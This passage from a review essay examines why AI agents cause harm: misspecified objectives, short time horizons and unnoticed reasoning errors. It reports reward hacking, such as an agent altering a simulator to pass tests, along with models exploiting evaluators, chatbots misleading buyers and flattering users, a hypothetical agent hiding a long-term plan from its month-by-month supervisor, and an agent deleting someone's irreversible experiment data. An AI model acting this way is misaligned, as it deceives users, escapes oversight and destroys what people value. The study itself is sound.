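Here $v$ is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective with full competence, including an allowance for how much that value varies. The factor $p$ is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $p$ matters because the agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the objective has to identify many safe outcomes as alternatives.

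With invented values of $V$ = 0.5, $v$ = 0.001 and $p$ = one in a million, the bracket is about 4 and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. An objective that meets this minimum may still be unsafe. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, estimating that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

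Their pessimism depends on how much an agent can infer about one outcome from another. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, but anyone who knows that a broken vase is bad can guess that a broken lamp is bad too. Marklund and his co-authors extend the result to groups of outcomes, where every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that grouping helps little, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones tend to be too. But they assume that the value of one group provides no information about the value of another, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

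Their main example also connects the second view with the first. A power company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Making the simulator more accurate might not prevent the resulting blackout.

The same paper proves that a weaker agent can do good with a poor objective. However little information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit will produce better results than uninformed behaviour if the designer restrains the agent enough. As in the river example, results improve at first as the agent becomes more powerful, then get worse.

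### A health programme that counted costs

Theorems can't show how often real systems meet their conditions. The best-documented case in a deployed system is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This care was meant for people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more to treat.

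Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, which outside researchers rarely get to see. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

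The algorithm predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so it did not underestimate what Black patients would cost. But Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate their need. The researchers simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

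They then trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. This experiment is unusually strong evidence for the second view because only the objective differed.

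Doctors corrected little of the bias. They could also review the records of patients who scored above the 55th percentile and decide whether to enrol them. Of the people enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returned to the case to study how the choice of inputs matters when an algorithm predicts a proxy. Extra inputs can do harm here. The distance to the nearest clinic, for example, would probably improve a forecast of costs, since people who live far away get less treatment, but it would also move sick people in remote places further down the list.

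The algorithm ranked patients but did not plan, so it was not an agent in the full sense. The case shows that accurately predicting the wrong quantity can harm many people, but we can't learn from it what happens as an agent gets better at pursuing a proxy.

### What happens as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested that directly. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing for a diabetic, and a video game. They made the agents more capable through larger neural networks, longer training, finer control over their actions or better observations, and measured both the proxy reward and the true reward.

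In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

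The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly as the network grew, so tests of smaller agents would have given little warning. The epidemic task bears closely on world models. The agent chose how strict the distancing rules should be, and its proxy reward omitted the political cost of strict rules. More frequent testing gave the agent a more accurate picture of the infection, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

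The pattern did not always hold. In the video game, one group of agents earned proxy reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. In this group, agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points, which was the true objective. The type of proxy also seems to matter. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy included everything people wanted but gave part of it too little weight, and in four of the five where the proxy replaced or omitted something or covered only part of the road network. These are only nine cases, but they fit the claim that omissions are more dangerous than misjudged weights.

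Pan's agents could learn what people want only from their reward and observations. Language models have also read a great deal about what people want, and recent tests on them give mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checked their programs with hidden tests. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. Even the best models scored lower on the hidden tests, but the drop was smaller for stronger models, which is the opposite of Pan's pattern.

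Other results are closer to Pan's. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured whether models could predict what an automatic evaluator would accept and explain how to exploit it. Both this ability and cheating appeared only above a certain model size. Training on instructions strengthened the ability in all three model families tested, although safety training could partly stop models from using it. The contrast with *SpecBench* may mean that a model must be fairly capable to cheat, but that even more capable models have less need to cheat because they can do the work.

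The kind of training can matter more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test of tool use in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey warns against drawing a general rule about scale from comparisons between models.

Searching harder with an unchanged model can also reduce quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which a model wrote many answers and the one with the highest proxy reward was chosen. With more answers, the true quality of the chosen one sometimes fell, and it fell further when the proxy had learned from fewer or noisier examples. This drop looks more like the optimizer's curse than an omission by the designer. In some runs, quality recovered when the number of answers became very large.

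All these tests on language models measure reward hacking, where the agent does the task badly or not at all, rather than damage to things outside the task. They show that language models can exploit a gap between a proxy and its purpose, but they are weak evidence about how often a model that does its task well will cause such damage.

### When the instruction is merely silent

A formula gives zero weight to everything it omits, such as the fish below the reservoir, but an instruction in ordinary language can leave out things the user values. The user who lost the family photographs in a desktop clean-up hadn't mentioned them, but a human assistant would have known to keep them.

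The main reply to the second view is based on this difference. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that designers who specify a task usually mean it "subject to common-sense constraints", which nobody in 2016 could write down. A capable language model has learned many of those constraints from text, so people may no longer need to specify them. *SpecBench* supports this reply, since the stronger models it tested were better at inferring what the specification and tests were for. Benchmarks that give agents vague instructions test the reply more directly.

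Nay (2023) points out in *Law Informs Code* that neither legislators nor the parties to a contract can foresee every situation their law or contract will have to cover. The law deals with this partly through standards, such as a trustee's duty to act in a client's interest, which people can apply to situations nobody predicted. Nay proposes that AI systems learn from legal texts and decisions how to interpret human instructions in the same way.

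If the reply is right, harm from an instruction that leaves something out is partly a failure of the world model. The agent that deleted the photographs may have had a poor model of its user's wishes, and a better model could have saved the photographs. Marklund's assumption that the value of one outcome reveals little about the value of another would also be too pessimistic for an agent with a better model.

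But an agent can know what people want and still not act on it. R1-Zero and V3 came from the same model, and further training is unlikely to have removed R1-Zero's knowledge that users dislike cheating. Yet R1-Zero exploited loopholes 23 times as often as V3. An omission in a user's instruction may be harmless while the reward used in training still leaves something out, and the agent's behaviour depends on both the instruction and the reward.

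Common sense also gives no exact weights. A language model in charge of the reservoir would have learned that fish lay eggs in gravel and that people would rather not kill them, but not how many megawatt-hours the company should give up to protect them, because the company, the anglers and the town would each give a different figure. Nay proposes that the agent consult the law, which he considers the most legitimate record of what a society has agreed to value. A legal minimum flow for the river would settle the tradeoff, but where no such rule exists, somebody still has to choose the number.

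## Third view: the AI and the people affected look ahead over different times

Suppose the company, the anglers and the town agree on prices for fish, floods and lost storage. The reservoir agent's objective now includes all three at those prices, and its world model predicts them correctly. The agent may still let the reservoir fill with silt, because it plans one season at a time and a single season's silt costs almost nothing. According to the third view, much of the harm done by AI systems arrives after the period the agent plans for, and often after the period its supervisor checks, so neither weighs it against the benefit.

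The best argument for this view is that the usual corrections don't catch harm that appears late. People complain about a flooded street the same day. But a supervisor who reviews the reservoir season by season never sees a reason to object to the silt. By the time the loss is obvious, forty seasons of decisions have caused it, and no single one stands out. Much shorter delays can matter too, as they did for Zillow, an American property company that bought houses months before it could learn what they would sell for.

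### How a discount factor reverses a choice

Take a plan that pays 10 now and costs 1 a year for the next 20 years. With a discount factor of γ per year, its value is

$$V = 10 - (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{20}) = 10 - \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{20})}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor per year | Weight of the last year's cost | All 20 costs together | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 3.95 | +6.05 |
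| 0.9 | 0.12 | 7.91 | +2.09 |
| 0.93 | 0.23 | 10.17 | −0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 18.03 | −8.03 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 accepts the plan and an agent with 0.99 rejects it, though both predict the same costs and agree on how bad they are. At 0.8 the agent would accept the plan even if the costs never ended, because a cost of 1 a year forever has a discounted total of only 4. A fixed planning horizon can have the same effect. An agent that doesn't discount but ignores everything after five years values the plan at +5.

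The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. If each step is a day, even a factor of 0.99 shrinks to about 0.026 over a year. The 20 annual costs then count for less than 0.03 in total, so the plan looks almost as good as a gain of 10 with no costs.

### Approval before the result is known

A chatbot that gives advice usually has no explicit discount factor for outcomes in its user's life. Its effective horizon depends on when people judge its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give such answers. The raters judge at the end of the conversation, when they can tell whether an explanation is clear, but if the answer recommends buying a television or getting a divorce, they have to guess how it will turn out. *Position* (Anderson,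 Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem in which evidence about later outcomes is sparse and noisy, so training follows the signal that is plentiful and quick.

The answer also influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this point into mathematics by comparing two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $s$ be the state of the world after it, such as which televisions really have 8K resolution, $z$ the user's state of mind, and $U$ the benefit the user eventually gets. In simplified form,

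$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot|z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s,z)]$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is the forecast of a world model that was not given the conversation. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the foresight value rises because the user now believes the television is better than it is. The hindsight value can change only through what the user does next, and a user who buys the wrong television ends up worse off.

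RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) trains on the second value. After the chatbot answers, a simulated user decides what to buy and a world model simulates the consequence. An evaluator rates the answer only after this simulation. The world model may be inaccurate, but the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot had a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, and the user had to ask about them. A larger language model served as the user, the evaluator and the world model, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. True utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the feature the user needed. For a suitable purchase, it was the cheapest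 suitable price divided by the price paid.

In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction almost to the maximum but lowered true utility to −0.51 with one training algorithm and −0.71 with another. Training on hindsight ratings brought true utility to +0.18 with both. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two options had 8K resolution when none did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did. Even when the chatbot's own, much smaller model served as the world model that simulated the consequences, hindsight training brought true utility to +0.12 with the second algorithm.

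The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten of the shopping scenarios and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. The participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
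|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for the third view, because a company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between a chatbot that served its customers and one that misled them.

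The experiment is a clean test of when to ask for feedback, but not of harm that takes years to appear. The delay lasted a few minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the only consequence participants saw was a single fact about a product. Liang and his co-authors acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

Their mathematics indicates how hard longer delays would be. If the simulation stops after $N$ steps, the consequences it leaves out can change a comparison between two policies by at most

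$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 if the simulation stops at once, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99 it is still 60 after 50 steps. An evaluator who cares about the distant future therefore needs a very long simulation, and the simulation lemma shows how small prediction errors can accumulate over that distance. The limit above covers only the consequences that the simulation leaves out, not its mistakes about the rest.

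### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. In an earlier statement,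 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The trial with users could not correct the training signal because both relied on people's reactions during or soon after a conversation. This supports the third view, but less strongly than the experiment with shoppers does. OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no test of the same update without the thumbs signal. It also did not measure what happened to users later. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the flattery was obvious, and subtler flattery might have remained in use much longer.

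### Alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (late 2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google define the general problem, which they call alignment myopia, as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They argue that current training treats what users like in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them later, and that the two differ in four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotional life, and people's sense of who they are and what they control. For example, a student approves when an assistant finishes an exercise for them, but discovers in the exam that they haven't learned the skill.

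Denton and her co-authors base their case on a review of other people's studies. One followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Others found lasting benefits, such as less loneliness among people who already had some social contacts. They don't claim that training methods are the only cause of the harms, and they concede that researchers struggle to trace a long-term outcome to a particular behaviour of a model because so much else happens in a user's life.

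In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people with the neutral one did. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

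The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance only as an exploratory measure. They also produced the flattery with written instructions, so the experiment can't show that training on approval causes flattery. It does show that users can prefer an AI that leaves them slightly worse off a few weeks later.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs were rated more favourably than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have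 counted it as a success, because the regret came only after the message was sent.

### An agent that looks further ahead than its supervisor

An AI can also plan further ahead than the people overseeing it. Suppose the company fixes the silt problem by giving the reservoir agent a horizon of forty years, but its supervising engineer still approves its actions month by month. The agent asks to close a side channel for a few weeks each spring. This reduces electricity output slightly, the engineer assumes it is maintenance, and nothing goes wrong that month. After ten springs the channel has silted up, the wetland it fed has dried out, and the whole river runs through the turbines. The agent intended this from the start, because thirty years of extra electricity outweighed the small early losses and its objective did not include the wetland. An agent that planned only one season ahead would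 have had no reason to close the channel.

If the engineer checks one month of consequences and the agent counts 480 months, the agent chooses its actions partly for their effects in the 479 months that nobody checks. Training on the engineer's approval would make matters worse, because the agent would learn to avoid plans whose damage appears within the month but would not be trained to avoid plans whose damage appears later. Lem's story of the toothpaste and the baldness treatment has the same structure, since a reviewer who tested each product separately would have approved both.

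A short review can also block good plans. An engineer who looks only at this month's figures would refuse to flush out the silt. Some researchers would therefore restrict agents to steps whose value an overseer can judge in advance, as in a training method called MONA. The evidence for this direction is weaker than for the other and consists mainly of arguments and invented cases. The best-documented accidents with agents, such as the deleted database, did their damage within seconds or hours.

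### Learning the wrong goal from the wrong horizon

An AI that is wrong about how far ahead people look can also learn the wrong goal. Engineers who can't write down what people want sometimes let an AI infer it from what people do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The AI looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour, and to do this it must assume how far ahead the people were looking.

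Suppose that flushing the reservoir costs 1 today and preserves storage worth 0.1 a year for forty years. A manager who discounts at 0.9 per year values that storage at 0.89 today, so he doesn't flush. An agent watches the manager and wrongly assumes a factor of 0.99. At that factor, 0.1 a year would be worth 3.3 today, and the manager would have flushed. The agent therefore concludes that the storage is worth at most 0.03 a year to the manager, less than a third of the true figure. It plans with this value and never flushes either. The agent's long horizon doesn't help, because it has mistaken the manager's impatience for a low value of storage.

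Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the standard methods cannot guarantee the right goal if they assume the wrong discount factor. They found this surprising, since researchers typically choose the factor "in a somewhat arbitrary way". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that any error in the factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and two unrelated rewards are roughly 0.5 apart. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct factor would lead to a nearly correct goal.

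Their explanation uses a world with three states. A person can go from $s_0$ straight to $s_2$, or make a detour through $s_1$. Take any reward, add $\gamma_1 x$ to the first step of the detour and subtract $x$ from the second. For somebody with discount factor $\gamma_1$, the value of the detour changes by

$$\gamma_1 x - \gamma_1 x = 0$$

so the old and new rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, and no amount of observation can tell them apart. For somebody with factor $\gamma_2$, the value changes by

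$$\gamma_1 x - \gamma_2 x = (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,x$$

With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and $x$ = 1,000, the detour gains 10, which may be enough to make it the better route. An AI that assumes the wrong factor can therefore find a reward that fits everything it saw and still recommend the wrong plan.

This is a worst case. When the two factors are close, $x$ has to be very large, and few people's preferences include a huge bonus followed one step later by an equally huge penalty that cancels it. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is not one of them.

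A more ordinary difficulty is that people don't seem to have a constant discount factor. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that they tend to discount hyperbolically, so a day's delay matters more to them if it starts today than if it starts a year from now. One simple version gives a reward that is $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and a healthy lunch is worth 10 but pays off one step later. When the doughnut is five steps away, the lunch has the higher discounted value (1.43 against 1), but at the shop door the doughnut does (6 against 5). With a constant discount factor, the preference would never reverse.

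*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) compares two people tempted by a doughnut shop. Alice doesn't foresee that she will want to stop once she is near it. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she behaves differently. An AI that assumed both were consistent planners would mistake their different behavior for different tastes, and might end up ordering doughnuts for Alice.

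Researchers have tried to infer the horizon along with the goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward but discount the future differently, such as doctors who wean patients more or less aggressively. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends learning both together, but finds that when the AI has seen only a few demonstrations, assuming a shorter horizon than the true one can give better results in unfamiliar situations. The AI then has fewer policies to choose among, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

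### Is a wrong horizon just a wrong objective?

Supporters of the second view can object that a mismatch in time horizons is just another badly specified objective. The discount factor is part of the formula that the agent maximises, and a thumbs-up is a proxy for benefit just as medical cost was a proxy for illness. Anderson and colleagues call training for momentary approval "an incomplete objective". The experience of recommender systems also supports this objection. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms that had pursued clicks turned to long-term measures, such as whether users kept coming back. But people also return to services that harm them, so the longer horizon did little good when platforms measured the wrong thing.

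The objectors are right mathematically. An engineer could leave the discount factor at 0.8 and subtract 18 from the 20-year plan's reward on the first day to account for its later harm, and the agent would reject the plan. But someone would first have to calculate the 18 by forecasting twenty years of harm, which the agent's planning was supposed to do.

The practical reply is that the two faults need different repairs. Adding silt to the agent's objective achieves little if the agent discounts the damage to almost nothing. In the shopping experiment, the evaluators rated satisfaction in both conditions, but in one they did so before learning the outcome and in the other after. Skalse and Abate's result strengthens the reply, because the same reward can rank plans differently under different discount factors. Even if an engineer lists everything people value and gives each item the right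 weight, the best plan can still depend on the discount factor. The wetland was missing from the agent's objective, but a supervisor who looked ten years ahead could have saved it without changing that objective.

Someone therefore has to choose the horizon as well as the prices, and the people affected will disagree about it. A manager who expects to leave in three years would pick a very different discount factor from a family that expects to stay in the valley for three generations. With a discount factor of 0.8 a year, a harm that reaches the grandchildren in fifty years counts for about one seventy-thousandth as much as the same harm today.

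## Fourth view: a mistake in reasoning goes unnoticed

The reservoir agent flooded the town because it misread 6 feet as 6 metres. According to the fourth view, much of the harm that agents do starts with a mistake like this early in their work. Nobody notices the mistake, and everything the agent does afterwards is sensible given that mistake.

This explanation is easy to confuse with a faulty world model, since the agent believes something false in both cases. But here the agent could have found its mistake using the information it had. The company's documents gave the correct limit at the bridge, and the agent only had to read them again. Careful thought would not have helped it foresee the great storm, because the simulator never produced one.

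### Failed commands and wrong decisions

An agent that misspells a command can usually correct it at once, because the computer prints an error message. A wrong decision often produces no such message. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. The plan was wrong, but the command was valid and did what the agent intended, so the computer reported no error. They collected more than 3,100 runs (single attempts at a task) and found that planning and memory errors came to dominate the failures as tasks grew longer.

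A wrong decision can also do more damage than a slip, because the agent applies all its skill to carrying it out. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and identified the decisive error in each. In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing project. Its second step, a command to enter the project's folder, failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean that the command had worked, and built every page in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its finished work to the project's history and learned that the folder it was in contained no project.

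Half of the failed runs had gone wrong by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. The most common cause, at 31%, was an assumption about the task or the computer that the agent had not checked. For example, one more command would have shown the agent which folder it was in. In 58% of the runs, the information that would have prevented the error was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. In another 33%, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. At least for coding agents, these proportions support the fourth view over the first.

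### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of completing $n$ steps without error is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. By this calculation, agents should fail at nearly all long tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round. If $p$ is the chance of getting one step right, the longest task that the agent completes with probability $s$ has about

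$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at $p$ = 0.99 and 693 steps at $p$ = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a test of single steps would hardly register, lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

The main reply to the pessimistic calculation is that agents can correct themselves. By late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Zhao and colleagues examined 610 successful runs and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. If an agent with a 1% error rate repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, instead of 100. The safe length of a task therefore depends on both how many errors the agent makes and what share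 of them it catches.

Success rates on real tasks also depart from the simple formula. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measured the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work might explain the results. If so, the tasks an agent completes half the time should be 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times as long. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

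But such data cannot show that agents get more reliable during a task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step, half have 5%, and neither rate changes. The average at the first step is 2.55%. After 100 steps, nearly all runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is 0.13%. In Zhao's experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. This was largely because the longer version came with longer lists to read.

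### Whether one error leads to the next

Researchers have to control the errors a model makes to find out how an error affects later steps. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, a model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

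Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the record of earlier turns, or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models became. Larger models were less affected by long records, but their own earlier errors still reduced their accuracy.

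Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from how language models learn, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors. They also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked similar, though they caution that these judgments are subjective.

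Models that reason at length in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. They could also do many more additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, while models that answered directly managed six at most. Telling models to check their previous work helped little. Some improved at first, but their checks then filled the space available for text, and others made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

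Reasoning in writing seems to fix self-conditioning, but it doesn't fix the problem the fourth view describes. A model whose earlier errors don't make new ones more likely still adds the next number, correctly, to a total that is already wrong. The reservoir agent did the same when it correctly compared 2.5 with 6.

### The first mistake in 2,518 runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs, of which 1,851 were command-line tasks, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may do better.

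A step counted as a mistake if the agent made a decision that changed something, rather than just reading, and that decision was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was.

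The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent still completed the task in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5% of the 1,122, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. Agents that noticed a mistake had usually seen an error message, and the agent caught a mistake without one in only about one run in seven.

Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. The fourth view predicts this pattern because it implies that many failed commands result from an earlier bad decision.

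Another result fits this view less well. Agents repairing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but completed 72% of the tasks anyway, because a failing test showed them that something was wrong. Agents at the command line usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19% of the tasks. Within each type of task, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not. Recovery seems to depend more on an outside check of the work than on whether the agent recognises its error.

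Rahman and colleagues describe the figures on recovery and detection as directional. A language model judged whether agents had noticed their mistakes. Of the failed runs, 43% had no identifiable first mistake. Those runs went wrong gradually, so a single bad decision doesn't explain them.

In the study's most striking case, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of somebody's long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, yet the automatic test scored the run as solved. A separate safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Of more than a thousand solved runs, only 3 to 14 included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model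 did the judging, but the success rate counts all of them as successes.

The statistics on first mistakes can miss harmful actions like this deletion, because annotators looked for steps that led away from completing the task, and deleting the experiment helped to complete it. More than half of the 65 unsafe actions were in steps that the annotators had marked as correct. The second view could also explain the deletion, since the task gave no value to the experiment. The agent may have wrongly assumed that the directory was disposable, or it may never have considered whether anyone needed it.

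### Errors in streaks

Rahman and colleagues also counted how often one wrong step follows another. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, and 40.4% were wrong after a wrong one. A simple model shows what these two numbers imply. Suppose that the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let $a$ = 0.030 be the chance after a correct step, $b$ = 0.404 the chance after a wrong one, and $w$ the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. Every wrong step follows either a correct step or a wrong one, so

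$$w = (1-w)\,a + w\,b, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w = \frac{a}{1-b+a} = \frac{0.030}{0.626} \approx 4.8\%.$$

After each wrong step, the streak ends with probability $1-b$ = 0.596, so an average streak lasts $1/0.596 \approx 1.7$ steps.

| Task | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Wrong in the long run (model) | Wrong in the data | Average streak (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
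| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 1.7 steps |
| Command line | 5.3% | 58.1% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 2.4 steps |

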